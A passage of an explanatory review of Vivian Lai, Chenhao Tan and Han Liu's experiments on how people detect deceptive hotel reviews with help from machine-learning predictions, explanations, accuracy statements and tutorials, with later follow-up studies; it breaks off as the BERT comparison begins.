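# Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan's studies of deception detection and human decisions with AI help

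## The hotel-review task and what the studies measured

Between 2019 and 2021, the computer scientists Vivian Lai, Chenhao Tan and Han Liu published three sets of experiments on how people make decisions with help from artificial intelligence. Participants judged a series of cases, most of them with help from a machine learning model, a program that learns patterns from examples with known answers. The researchers wanted to know whether the help made people more accurate and how much control people could keep over the decision. Lai was Tan's doctoral student at the University of Colorado Boulder, and Liu worked in the same lab. Lai's doctoral thesis, *Empowering Humans in Human-AI Decision Making* (2022), has a chapter on each of the first two studies.

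Two of the three studies asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones. Lai and Tan published the first, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, at FAT* 2019, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Lai, Liu and Tan published the second, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, at CHI 2020, a conference on human-computer interaction. In the third, *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, which appeared in the CSCW 2021 proceedings on cooperative work, Liu, Lai and Tan instead had people predict whether defendants would reoffend and guess professions from short biographies.

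### Where the reviews came from

Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, built the first half of the dataset at Cornell University. They posted 400 tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market where crowdworkers do small jobs for small fees, and paid one dollar for each accepted review. They asked each crowdworker to imagine working in a hotel's marketing department for a boss who wants a fake customer review for a travel site. The review had to sound realistic and flatter the hotel. Each writer got the hotel's name and website, had up to 30 minutes, and could submit only once. A deceptive review in this dataset is therefore one that a paid crowdworker wrote about a stay that never took place.

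For the genuine reviews, Ott and colleagues collected all 6,977 TripAdvisor reviews of the same 20 Chicago hotels. They dropped reviews that had fewer than five stars, were not in English, were under 150 characters or were by first-time authors. From the remaining 2,124, they drew 400 with roughly the same spread of lengths as the deceptive reviews, so that length alone would not show which reviews were genuine.

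These 800 reviews are all positive. *Negative Deceptive Opinion Spam*, by Ott, Cardie and Hancock, later added 800 negative reviews, bringing the total to 800 genuine and 800 deceptive. Lai and Tan say the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, which is true only of the positive ones. The 400 genuine negative reviews came from Expedia, Hotels.com, Orbitz, Priceline, TripAdvisor and Yelp, according to the catalogue entry for the *Deceptive Opinion Spam Corpus v1.4* (2022).

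The deceptive reviews are known to be fake because Ott and colleagues commissioned them. The genuine labels are slightly less certain, since no one checked that the reviewers had stayed at the hotels. Ott and colleagues chose the hotels with the most reviews because they expected popular hotels to attract less fraud, and they excluded first-time authors for a similar reason.

People do badly at this task. Ott and colleagues gave 160 of the reviews to three undergraduates, who got 61.9%, 56.9% and 53.1% right, when chance would give 50%. Only the best score was above chance by a statistically significant margin. All three students tended to believe the reviews, and one called fewer than 12% of them deceptive when half were. They also hardly agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.11, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Ott and colleagues attributed this to untrained readers relying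 on cues that have little to do with deception. It probably also matters that the reader has only the text, while the writer had the hotel's website open.

Ott and colleagues first tried crowdworkers as judges but gave up because some seemed to click at random. Lai and Tan went back to crowdworkers, with an attention check and a two-cent bonus for each correct answer. Without help, their participants judged 51.1% of the reviews correctly.

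### How the model decides

Lai and Tan used 80% of the reviews (1,280) to train a model and held back the other 320 as a test set. The model and the participants then faced the same 320. Their model was a linear support vector machine, or linear SVM, which gives every word a fixed weight and decides by the weighted sum. It treats a review as a bag of words: it registers which words occur and ignores their order. Ott and colleagues write the rule as

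verdict = sign(w · x + b)

Here x lists the words in the review, w lists their weights, and b is a constant that shifts the score up or down. A positive score marks the review as genuine, and a negative score marks it as deceptive.

Take an invented review, "My husband and I loved the small bathroom", with made-up weights:

| my | husband | and | I | loved | the | small | bathroom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
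| −0.9 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +0.8 |

The weights add up to −0.6. Adding b, which is +0.1, gives a score of −0.5, so the predicted label is "deceptive". If "We" replaces "My husband and I", and "we" has a weight of +0.2, the weights add up to +1.6 and the score is +1.7. The predicted label changes to "genuine", although the claim about the bathroom is the same. The calculation does not take into account whether the bathroom is small or whether anyone stayed there.

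Training sets the weights so that, as far as possible, genuine reviews score above zero and deceptive ones below, with a wide gap between them. The signs in the example are based on real ones. In Ott and colleagues' most accurate model, "my", "husband", "luxury", "vacation" and "Chicago" counted towards deceptive, while "bathroom", "floor", "location" and "small" counted towards genuine. They interpret this to mean that people who invent a stay find it hard to make up spatial detail, so they write about their companions and the occasion instead.

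Lai and Tan's linear SVM classified 87% of the test reviews correctly, and the one in the 2020 study classified 86.3% correctly. More complicated models can do somewhat better, but Lai and Tan preferred a linear one because it already did much better than people and is easy to explain. The words with the largest weights are the reasons for its prediction, and an interface can highlight them.

### Accuracy and agreement

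Accuracy is the share of reviews that a participant labels correctly. Agreement is the share on which the participant's answer matches the predicted label. Lai and Tan call agreement "trust" and compute it only where participants saw the predicted label.

Two people can score the same on one measure and differently on the other. Suppose Ann and Ben each judge 20 reviews, and the model is right about 17 of them. Each agrees with the model 16 times.

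| | Ann | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agrees, model right | 16 | 13 |
| Agrees, model wrong (overtrust) | 0 | 3 |
| Disagrees, model right (undertrust) | 1 | 4 |
| Disagrees, model wrong | 3 | 0 |
| Agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 65% |

Ann identified the model's three mistakes, while Ben overruled it only where it was right. Liu and colleagues adopted the labels "overtrust" and "undertrust" for the 2021 paper. Someone who always agrees with the model gets the same score, which is 85% in this example. Each disagreement adds a correct answer if the model was wrong and removes one if it was right. So a person outperforms the model only if it was wrong in more than half of the cases where they disagree, and a model that is right 87% of the time makes few errors.

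"Trust" here means agreement with the model's label, which can occur without any trust in the model. A participant who ignored the label and tossed a coin would still match it about half the time, and someone good at judging reviews would often match an accurate model without trusting it. Differences in agreement between groups who saw different displays are therefore more informative than the level in any one group.

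The first two studies do not measure human agency, the degree to which the decision remains the person's own. Lai and Tan arrange their displays on a spectrum from full human agency to full automation, according to how strongly each one pushes people towards the model's answer. Lai and colleagues adapted the spectrum in 2020 and say that its order approximates their intuition. When either paper reports a tradeoff between performance and agency, only performance has been measured, and agency is a judgement about the interface.

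### The case for keeping a person in charge

Lai and Tan reject letting the model decide alone, on ethical and legal grounds, even though its accuracy is 87% and people's is about 50%. They argue that governments should not have the authority to block information automatically, and give "fake news" as an example. Their legal example is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a ruling about COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Loomis argued that considering such a score at sentencing violated his right to due process. The court disagreed and upheld the lower court's order, but ruled that judges may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and that they must be told of the tool's limitations. Lai and Tan set out to study roughly this arrangement, in which a person decides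 with a model's advice.

In their 2020 paper, Lai and colleagues also argue that detecting deceptive reviews differs from recognising objects in photographs. People define the right answer in object recognition, so a model that copies them well is ready to automate the task. Whether a review is deceptive depends on what its writer did, which readers cannot see. A model may find patterns in reviews that people don't know about, and some of those patterns will be accidents of the dataset. Lai and colleagues hope that people who understand the patterns could spot the accidental ones.

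All of this fits sentencing better than hotel reviews. A travel site that deletes a suspicious review is not a government blocking information, and sites already automate part of the work. Ignat, Xu and Mihalcea (2024) note in *MAiDE-up* that Booking.com uses both specialised staff and automated systems to find and remove fake reviews.

For reviews, the error rate is a more convincing reason not to let a model delete them on its own. Half of the reviews in the dataset are deceptive, but the share on a real site is presumably much lower. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, cite a UK government study that estimated that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms are fake. Suppose the share is exactly one in ten and a model correctly classifies 87% of both fake and honest reviews. Out of 1,000 reviews, it would catch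 87 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag 117 of the 900 honest ones, so more than half of the reviews it deleted would be genuine.

### Limits of the testbed

The crowdworkers who wrote the deceptive reviews had no hotel to promote and no reputation to protect. Nearly 12% of the submissions in the positive half were recorded as taking under a minute, though Ott and colleagues suspect that those writers began before the timer started. Lai and colleagues concede that the task "may differ from intentionally malicious deception". The positive genuine reviews came from people who had posted on TripAdvisor before, while the deceptive ones came from crowdworkers doing a one-dollar task. Some of what the model learned may therefore be differences between these two groups of writers that have little to do with lying. The cues to deception also seem to depend on the setting. Earlier research had found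 that liars say "I" less often, but Ott and colleagues found that they said it more in these reviews.

Better data is hard to find. Amazon and Yelp have released collections of fake reviews, but Fornaciari, Cagnina and Rosso point out in *Fake Opinion Detection* that the companies disclosed little about how they compiled them. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check the labels. Commissioned fakes are reliably labeled, but their realism is doubtful.

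Every review is of a hotel in one city. Ott and colleagues at least tested their models on hotels that were not in the training data, but Lai and colleagues split the reviews at random, so their test reviews closely resemble the training reviews. This makes the model look better than it would on less familiar reviews and gives people few chances to correct it.

The task also uses only text, so participants could not look at the account behind a review or at what else it had posted, as investigators at a real site can. Lai and Tan mention in a footnote that a fraudster could copy a genuine review word for word, and then no analysis of the wording could tell the two apart.

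### Machine-written reviews

Ott and colleagues paid a dollar for each fake review. Ignat and colleagues used GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, to generate 10,000 hotel reviews for $250 to $300, or about three cents each.

Meng and colleagues tested whether people can recognise AI-written reviews. They took 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and had OpenAI's o1 model write 25 more, with prompts that asked for typos, slang and uneven lengths. The 288 British participants each judged all 50 reviews and got 50.8% right. They recognised 65.8% of the real reviews and 35.8% of the fakes, and their confidence had no significant relation to their accuracy. Seven language models given the same reviews scored between 35.6% and 50%. Most called nearly every review real, and one called all of them real, which gave it a score of 50% because half were. These were models of early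 2025, used without any training for the task, so later or specially trained systems might score differently.

Training makes a large difference. Ignat and colleagues mixed their GPT-4 reviews, which covered ten languages, with 10,000 real ones from Booking.com. Native speakers classified a sample with 71.5% accuracy. A language model trained on 16,000 of the reviews reached 94.8%, and a simpler classifier that relied mostly on word statistics reached 89.3%. People may have done better here than in Meng and colleagues' later experiment because the fakes were easier to spot. The judges tended to flag complex and formal writing, which Meng and colleagues had told their model to avoid.

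Another difference is that participants in these newer experiments had to say whether a machine wrote the review, whereas Lai and Tan's participants had to say whether the stay was imaginary. If a guest asks a chatbot to write up a real stay, the review is machine-written but not deceptive in the older sense.

The word weights from the Chicago reviews are probably the least useful part of the 2019 and 2020 work for detecting today's fakes. They reflect the habits of crowdworkers around 2011, and as Meng and colleagues warn, anyone can tell a language model to avoid a published list of telltale signs. The size of the benefit doesn't carry over either. People who follow a predicted label end up about as accurate as the model, so the gains in both studies depended on a model far better than its users. A trained detector like the one Ignat and colleagues built would recreate that situation, but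 most of the chatbots that Meng and colleagues tried would have led people to accept almost every fake as genuine. How people react to a label, a highlighted word or a claim of 87% accuracy is more likely to carry over, since it depends less on who wrote the review. Neither of the newer studies tested this, because their human judges had no help from a model.

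## Showing people a model's explanations, verdict and accuracy (2019)

Lai and Tan recruited nine groups of 80 crowdworkers and gave each group a different amount of help from the model. Each person judged 20 of the 320 test reviews, so each group produced 1,600 judgments, or five per review. All participants were in the United States, had completed at least 50 tasks on Mechanical Turk and had an approval rate of at least 99%. They first practised on three reviews from the training data, using the same display as in the main task, and saw the right answer after each one.

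Participants earned a dollar plus a two-cent bonus for each correct answer. Someone who guessed every time could expect about $1.20, and someone who always copied the model's verdict could expect about $1.35. The financial incentive to use the model well was therefore about 15 cents, for a task that took 11 minutes on average.

### From no help to a recommendation

The table lists the displays by the accuracy of the group that used them.

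| Condition | What participants saw besides the review | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | Nothing | 51.1% |
| Examples | The most similar genuine review and the most similar deceptive one | Slightly higher, not significant |
| Highlight | The ten words with the largest weights, in one colour | Slightly higher, significant |
| Heatmap | The same ten words, shaded by weight | Slightly higher, significant |
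| Label | The predicted label | 61.9% |
| Label and random heatmap | The label, with words shaded at random | About 69% |
| Label and examples | The label and the two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Label and heatmap | The label and the ten shaded words | 72.5% |
| Label and accuracy statement | The label and a sentence putting the model's accuracy at about 87% | 74.6% |

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) re-analyse the results and estimate that the random heatmap added 7 percentage points over the label alone.

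The highlights don't show which verdict each word counts towards, so "my" and "bathroom" look the same although they count towards opposite ones. Lai and Tan left this out because it would have given away the model's verdict.

Explanations helped only a little when shown without the label. Lai and Tan had expected the heatmap to work better than plain highlights, since the shading shows which words matter most, but the difference was not significant. They acknowledge that the highlights might not have helped at all without the practice reviews. One of these was deceptive and full of highlighted "my"s, and a participant described looking for the same pattern in later reviews. The participants who compared similar reviews took the longest, at 14.4 minutes, and did not do significantly better than the control group.

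The label made a much larger difference, even for participants who weren't told the model's accuracy. Participants who also saw the model's accuracy were the most accurate and the fastest, at 8.3 minutes. But no group came close to the 87% accuracy its members could have reached by always copying the label.

### How well participants spotted the model's mistakes

Participants who saw the label and the heatmap agreed with the model on 78.7% of reviews. Agreement was similar in the group that saw the accuracy statement. With the random heatmap, agreement was 73.4%, still significantly higher than with the label alone. Lai and Tan take the gap between the real and random heatmaps (p < 0.001) as evidence that the real word weights had an effect beyond placebo.

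Higher agreement with an accurate model raises accuracy whether or not people can tell its good verdicts from its bad ones. The published averages are enough to separate the two effects, although the following calculation is not in the paper. The model is wrong on 13% of the reviews. Let overtrust be the share of those wrong verdicts that participants accept. Their correct answers are then of two kinds:

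- they agree and the model is right: agreement − 0.13 × overtrust
- they disagree and the model is wrong: 0.13 × (1 − overtrust)

Adding these gives

accuracy = 0.13 + agreement − 0.26 × overtrust

For the heatmap group, 0.725 = 0.13 + 0.787 − 0.26 × overtrust, so overtrust is about 74%. The same figures imply that participants accepted about 79% of the correct verdicts, so they were almost as likely to accept a wrong verdict as a right one. If they had accepted 78.7% of the verdicts at random, they would have scored 71.2%, so choosing which ones to accept gained them only 1.3 percentage points.

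In all five groups that saw a label, people agreed with the model more often when its verdict was correct, and Lai and Tan conclude that people can "somewhat" tell when the model is right. But the difference was significant only with the accuracy statement (p < 0.001) and the random heatmap (p = 0.015), partly because the samples were small. The model misclassified about 42 of the 320 reviews, so each group made only about 210 judgments of wrong verdicts, and a gap of five points could easily be noise. Still, if real heatmaps helped people catch errors, one would not expect the difference to be significant with random highlights but not with real ones.

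Zhang, Liao and Bellamy raised this problem in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020). In their own experiment on predicting people's incomes, the model was 75% accurate and people were 63% accurate, and explanations did not significantly improve the joint decisions. They argue that explanations in the 2019 study made people trust the model more whether it was right or wrong, and that this helped only because the model was so much more accurate than the people. The calculation above supports their argument in the case of the heatmap.

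Participants who saw the accuracy statement seem to have been somewhat better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. If they also agreed with the model 78.7% of the time, their accuracy of 74.6% implies that they accepted about 81% of its right verdicts and 66% of its wrong ones. The difference between those two rates would be smaller if agreement was slightly higher.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result from the original data in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They compared participants with an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the model's verdict and an unaided person's judgment for each review. They split the participants' shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the model too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong reviews. The heatmap and accuracy-statement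 groups had similar reliance loss, but the accuracy-statement group had less discrimination loss.

It isn't obvious why. Guo and colleagues suggest that people learn from the statement how the model's verdicts relate to the truth. But the same sentence appeared with every review, so participants could not use it to identify the ones the model got wrong. Perhaps participants who knew that the model was usually right overruled it only when they had a strong reason.

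The same re-analysis shows that always following the model would have done better than every group. The ideal decision-maker would have done only marginally better than the model, because the unaided judgments added little. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementary performance, where a person and a model together do better than either alone.

Later experiments on other tasks also found that explanations do little to help people notice a model's errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations made people follow advice more often. Participants overrode incorrect advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, which was not a significant difference. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people got 24.6% of the problems right alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with an AI prediction,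 but there was no statistical evidence that adding explanations, heatmaps or probabilities improved on the prediction alone. Adding a heatmap to the label produced a large gain in 2019, but these results suggest it won't do so on every task.

### Telling people a false accuracy

Lai and Tan also tested false accuracy statements. The model and its verdicts stayed the same, but participants were told it was 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. They agreed with the model slightly less often as the stated accuracy fell, but still more often than participants who saw the verdict alone. Even those told that the model was 50% accurate did significantly better than those told nothing about its accuracy.

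This is strange, because a verdict that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so anyone who believed the statement had no reason to follow the label. Lai and Tan connect the result to research showing that many people, including doctors, find it hard to interpret numbers and act on them. A statement about a model's accuracy may also sound like a recommendation whatever the number is. The practice reviews could have weakened the number's effect too. They came from the model's training data, where it was probably right more often than on new reviews, so participants may have just seen it succeed three times in a row.

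When the display added that 50% accuracy means the model "is correct 5 out of 10 times", participants' agreement with the model fell by about 10 percentage points and their own accuracy by about 7, compared with showing the percentage without this explanation. Neither was then significantly different from its level when participants saw the label alone. Lai and Tan conclude that frequencies help people interpret accuracy figures.

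Accuracy fell about as much as one would expect if participants simply became more sceptical of every verdict. When a model is 87% accurate, rejecting one of its verdicts at random has an 87% chance of losing a correct answer and a 13% chance of gaining one. If agreement with the model fell by ten points, accuracy would therefore fall by 7.4 points. The new wording seems to have changed how often people followed the model, with little effect on which verdicts they followed.

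The frequencies also made participants worse at the task, because they helped them understand a stated accuracy that was false. Lai and Tan added frequencies only to the 50% and 60% statements, so the experiment does not show whether "correct 87 out of 100 times" would have brought people closer to the model's real accuracy. Earlier research cited in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) gives some reason for caution. Showing a model's confidence as a frequency made people's trust better calibrated but did not make their decisions more accurate.

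### Do explanations leave people more in control?

Lai and Tan see a tradeoff between performance and human agency. People do much better with the label, but showing it risks letting the model decide for them, especially when it comes with a statement of high accuracy. Lai and Tan argue that explanations can ease this tradeoff. People shown the label and heatmap together reached 72.5% accuracy, close to the 74.6% with the accuracy statement, without being told that the model was good. Lai and Tan think this display influences people less strongly and is therefore better for agency.

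This is hard to accept because participants in the two groups gave the model's answer about equally often. The heatmap therefore influenced their answers about as much as the accuracy statement did.

Much of the heatmap's influence also did not come from its content. In the 2025 re-analysis by Guo and colleagues, the real heatmap added 10 points of accuracy over the label alone, the examples added 8 and the random heatmap added 7. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 7 to 13 points for the real heatmap and from 3 to 10 for the random one. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that random shading produced about 70% of the real heatmap's gain. If meaningless shading can persuade people to accept a verdict, their acceptance is hardly a sign that they are using their own judgment. The accuracy statement at least gave them a true and relevant fact to consider.

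In the heatmap's favor, it raised agreement more than the random version did, and a reader can decide that a highlighted word is a silly reason to call a review fake. But unsigned highlights make this difficult because they don't show which verdict a word supports. People may not look very critically either. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), participants guessed ages from photographs with a model's help, and maps showed which parts of the picture had supposedly mattered. Random maps did not significantly lower trust in the predictions. Participants rated the random maps 4.71 out of 7, compared with 5.37 for good ones.

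Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any such explanation can help. A program computes the heatmap from the review and the verdict, so the heatmap contains no information that an ideal reader of both would lack. It can help only by drawing attention to something in the text that people miss. People miss a lot in this task, so a good explanation could help them considerably, but the 2019 heatmaps appear to have provided little of that potential help.

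### Keeping the person's judgment independent

Another way to protect human judgment is to hide the model's verdict until the person has decided. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten existing datasets, including the hotel reviews. In the procedure, a person and a model judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the model's verdict, breaks the tie. The researchers needed no new participants because they could pair up unaided judgments from earlier studies.

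On the hotel reviews, this procedure was 6.65 points more accurate than showing people the label alone, but 6.0 points less accurate than showing the label with the accuracy statement and 4.05 points less accurate than showing the label with the heatmap. It did worse than these two because unaided people are barely better than chance at this task. A person who is right 51.1% of the time will disagree with an 87% accurate model on about 49% of reviews. Each of those reviews then needs a second person to break the tie, and that person is also barely better than chance.

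It did better than ordinary advice in all ten datasets. Berger and colleagues count it as worse in only three explanation conditions, all from the hotel reviews. For tasks that people can do reasonably well, such as diagnosing skin cancer, independent judgments look more promising than they do in the 2019 data.

Berger and colleagues also found that people who saw only the label did so badly because they were poor at telling correct advice from incorrect advice and accepted too little advice overall. Accepting more of it, even without getting better at telling the two apart, would have let them match or beat the independent procedure. Greater acceptance probably also explains much of the benefit of the accuracy statement. But it doesn't preserve human judgment, because a participant who accepted all the advice would just be copying the model.

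### Showing the case against the verdict

Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, tried to reduce overtrust by giving people an argument for the opposite verdict. They trained two models on the same dataset, a linear SVM with 87% accuracy and a neural network with 79%. The models disagreed on 32 of the 320 test reviews. The researchers chose 20 of these, including eight that the SVM got wrong, and showed them to 178 participants in four groups.

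All four groups saw the SVM's verdict. One group saw nothing else, and another also saw highlights of the words that supported it. A third group saw those highlights, followed by the neural network's opposite verdict and the words that supported the second verdict. The last group saw the SVM's signed highlights, which marked words for and against its verdict in two colours.

Participants who saw the dissenting model accepted significantly fewer of the SVM's wrong verdicts than those who saw signed highlights (p = 0.009) or only supporting words (p < 0.001). This suggests that the effect came from a second model supporting the opposite verdict, rather than from extra information alone. The supporting highlights did not increase overtrust compared with the verdict alone, although Reingold and colleagues had predicted they would.

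Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Reingold and colleagues take this as a sign that participants had not begun to reject good verdicts along with bad ones, which would have lowered their accuracy. But such a loss would be hard to detect with the reviews chosen. The SVM was right on only 12 of the 20, so rejecting another 10% of its verdicts at random would lower accuracy by just two percentage points, compared with 7.4 on the full test set. Rejecting verdicts might reduce accuracy much more when the model is usually right.

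The selection also affects the comparison with unaided people. A separate group without help scored 61% on these reviews, about the same as the SVM and well above the 51.1% that unaided people scored in 2019. The participants had received a list of cues to deception from the 2020 study, which may have helped them too. Because people and the SVM were so evenly matched, the experiment could show a fall in overtrust, but the SVM had little chance of improving anyone's accuracy.

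The two models naturally disagreed on only a tenth of the test set, so Reingold and colleagues also looked for ways to create a dissenting model on demand. One method adds the review, labeled with the opposite verdict, to a small training set. With 320 training reviews, this reversed the verdict about 91% of the time, and the resulting models were still 84% accurate on average. But if a system can produce a dissenting opinion on almost any review, a dissent is no longer a reason to doubt the original verdict.

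## Teaching people the model's patterns before they judge (2020)

In the Chicago hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" is a strong sign of deception. Readers can't learn why from a highlight on the word, since people who really stayed in Chicago mention the city too. Lai and colleagues explain that people who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places in it. Their 2020 study tested whether people judge reviews better if they learn such patterns first.

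They distinguish two ways of using a model. In the emulating mode, as in object recognition, people already know the right answers, and explanations mainly help developers find faults before they automate the task. Deception detection belongs to the discovering mode, where people need to learn something new from an explanation, and they learn little from a highlighted word. The two modes are the ends of a continuum, because novices may still learn something new from a model that emulates experts.

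### Five tutorials

The simplest tutorial was a list of six guidelines, which Lai and colleagues paraphrased from earlier papers on these reviews. Participants had to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds. According to the list, deceptive reviews focus on things outside the hotel, such as husbands and vacations. They are also more emotional and contain more verbs, superlatives and phrases like "what a lovely day". Genuine reviews include more specific spatial details. None of the guidelines mentions the city's name, so they don't answer the question in the paper's title, "Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?"

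Three other tutorials used ten reviews from the training data. Participants judged each review first and then saw the right answer, the model's verdict and signed highlights, with red for words that counted towards deceptive and green for words that counted towards genuine. The tutorials differed in how the ten reviews were chosen:

- at random
- with SP-LIME, an existing algorithm that looks for examples covering many important words
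- with spaced repetition, a new algorithm based on research showing that people remember things better when they meet them again after a gap

The fifth tutorial showed the guidelines, then the spaced-repetition examples, then the guidelines again.

Both algorithms start by calculating the importance of each word j:

I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij)

Here W_ij is the weight of word j in training review i, or zero if the word is not one of the ten highlighted in that review. A word is therefore important if it has a large weight or is highlighted often. SP-LIME looks for the ten reviews with the highest total importance, counting each highlighted word once. It adds one review at a time, always the one that raises the total most, which guarantees at least 63% of the best possible total.

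Spaced repetition adds up the same importance values, but a word counts only if

last position − first position ≥ 3

where the positions are those of the reviews that highlight the word. Suppose a tutorial has only four reviews, and the important words are "Chicago" (5), "my" (4), "bathroom" (3) and "luxury" (2).

| Position | Highlighted words |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Chicago, my |
| 2 | bathroom |
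| 3 | my, luxury |
| 4 | Chicago |

Under SP-LIME the total is 14, and the fourth review adds nothing because "Chicago" has already appeared. Under spaced repetition the total is 5. "Chicago" counts because its two appearances are three places apart, but the two appearances of "my" are only two places apart, and the other words appear only once. If the last two reviews swap places, "my" counts and "Chicago" doesn't, so the total falls to 4. The SP-LIME total stays at 14 because it doesn't depend on the order.

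The model happened to classify all the example reviews correctly, as it usually does with its own training data, so the tutorials didn't show people any of its mistakes.

### Sixteen students think aloud

Before the large experiments, Lai and colleagues watched 16 engineering graduate students use the tutorials. Each group of four students got either the guidelines, the SP-LIME examples, the spaced-repetition examples or the combination. The students then gave their reasons aloud as they judged 20 reviews.

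All eight students who had read the guidelines remembered a couple of rules and applied them. Of the 12 who had seen examples, seven simply memorised words or matched patterns. "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive," one of them said. All 12 were confused about why the model had picked those words, and they made up reasons to help them remember. One student decided that nobody would take the time to write more than five lines. This didn't help, because Ott and colleagues had matched the lengths of the positive reviews in the dataset.

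Some students also thought that an AI had written the deceptive reviews. Lai and colleagues added a question to the later experiments to check that participants knew what "deceptive" meant. Students also wanted to consult the guidelines while judging, so the researchers let some participants in the second experiment do this.

### Training without further help

Lai and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance. The three main experiments each had 480 crowdworkers in six groups of 80. Each participant judged 20 test reviews and earned $2.50 plus five cents per correct answer.

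In the first experiment, one group had no training and the others each had one of the five tutorials. Nobody had help while judging. All the trained groups were more accurate than the untrained one, reaching about 60%, but the difference was significant only for the guidelines (p = 0.018) and the random examples (p = 0.007). Differences between the groups accounted for about 3% of the variation in people's accuracy.

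The tutorials did not differ significantly from one another, although Lai and colleagues had expected examples to work better than guidelines, selected examples better than random ones, and the combination best. There is therefore no sign that the selection algorithms helped.

It is also unclear how much the examples taught people about the model. Participants saw the highlights and learned the right answers to ten reviews, but no group practised on ten reviews without highlights, so some of the benefit may have come from ordinary practice. Practice can't explain the gain from the guidelines, which involved no practice reviews.

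Most participants (73.8%) called the training useful, and 90% did so for the combination. The random examples and the guidelines both improved accuracy, but participants were significantly less likely to call the examples useful, so their ratings were a poor guide to how much they had learned.

### Do signed highlights give away the verdict?

In the second experiment, everyone took the combined tutorial and then judged reviews with one of six levels of real-time assistance. Accuracy was about 60% without assistance, and unsigned highlights made no significant difference (p = 0.67). Signed highlights raised accuracy to about 70%. Adding the predicted label did not raise it significantly further, and neither did adding the guidelines and a statement that the model was about 86% accurate.

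Lai and colleagues conclude that after training, people can do well with signed highlights alone and so keep more agency than if they saw the verdict. But signed highlights come close to showing the verdict. A linear SVM decides by adding up word weights, and the colours show which verdict each of the ten largest weights supports. In one review from the tutorial, seven words were red ("ask", "back", "be", "Chicago", "I", "my" and "will") and three were green ("on", "that" and "very"). Someone could guess from the count alone, without reading the review, that the model's verdict is "deceptive". Such guesses will often be right, although one dark green word may outweigh several pale red ones and the words that aren't highlighted also affect the verdict.

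Some people do count the coloured words. In a similar experiment in *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2022) asked participants how they had recognised deceptive reviews. One who got eight out of ten right answered, "If it has more red than green." Lai and Tan had left the signs out in 2019 because the signs would reveal the model's verdict. If the colours already reveal most of it, it is unsurprising that the label added little in 2020.

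The results give no reason to think that people who saw only signed highlights relied less on the model than people who saw its label. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both were less accurate than the model (86.3%), so neither group simply copied it.

Highlights still have an advantage over a bare label, because a reader can ignore one bad cue and keep the rest. For example, Lai and colleagues suggest that "Chicago" in a review of a New York hotel might be a specific point of comparison, which a reader could notice. But the experiment did not measure whether participants used the highlights this way, and other evidence is discouraging. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), explanations that pointed out important features did not improve people's decisions and led them to accept wrong predictions. Example-based explanations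 reduced this problem, and people who had them did better than either people or the AI alone.

More encouragingly, the 2020 appendix reports that participants agreed with the model significantly more often when it was right than when it was wrong. In 2019 this difference was significant in only two of the five groups that saw a label. The tutorial may have helped people notice the model's errors, but the signed highlights were also new, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

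### Did some people outperform the model?

Of the 320 participants who had signed highlights, with or without further help, 26 (8.1%) got more of their 20 reviews right than the model did. In the first experiment, only 2 of 480 participants beat the model. Lai and colleagues see the increase as a hopeful sign that people and AI together could outperform AI alone.

Luck could produce a similar number, because each participant judged only 20 reviews. Suppose every participant has a 70% chance of being right on each review, the model has an 86.3% chance, and their errors are independent. On average, the model will then get 17.3 reviews right and a participant will get 14. The standard deviation of the gap is about 2.6 reviews, so a participant will get more right than the model about 7% of the time. That would be about 22 of the 320 participants, even though none is better than the model.

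The expected share of people who beat the model depends on the assumptions. People who follow the model share some of its errors, which makes it harder to beat. If they accept 60% of its wrong verdicts and their overall accuracy is still 70%, the expected share falls to about 4%, or 13 people. But people also differ in ability. If half are 80% accurate and half are 60% accurate, again with independent errors, it rises to about 12%, or 39 people. The observed 26 is well within this range.

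The increase since the first experiment was statistically significant, but some increase would be expected anyway because average accuracy was higher. At 60% accuracy, the first calculation gives less than 2%. To find out whether anyone really outperforms the model, researchers would need to test the highest scorers on many more reviews.

### A simple model and a better one

The third experiment compared the linear SVM with BERT, a neural network that takes account of a word's context. BERT classified 90.9% of the test reviews correctly, 4.6 percentage points more than the SVM. Lai and colleagues wanted to know whether people would also learn better from the more accurate model.

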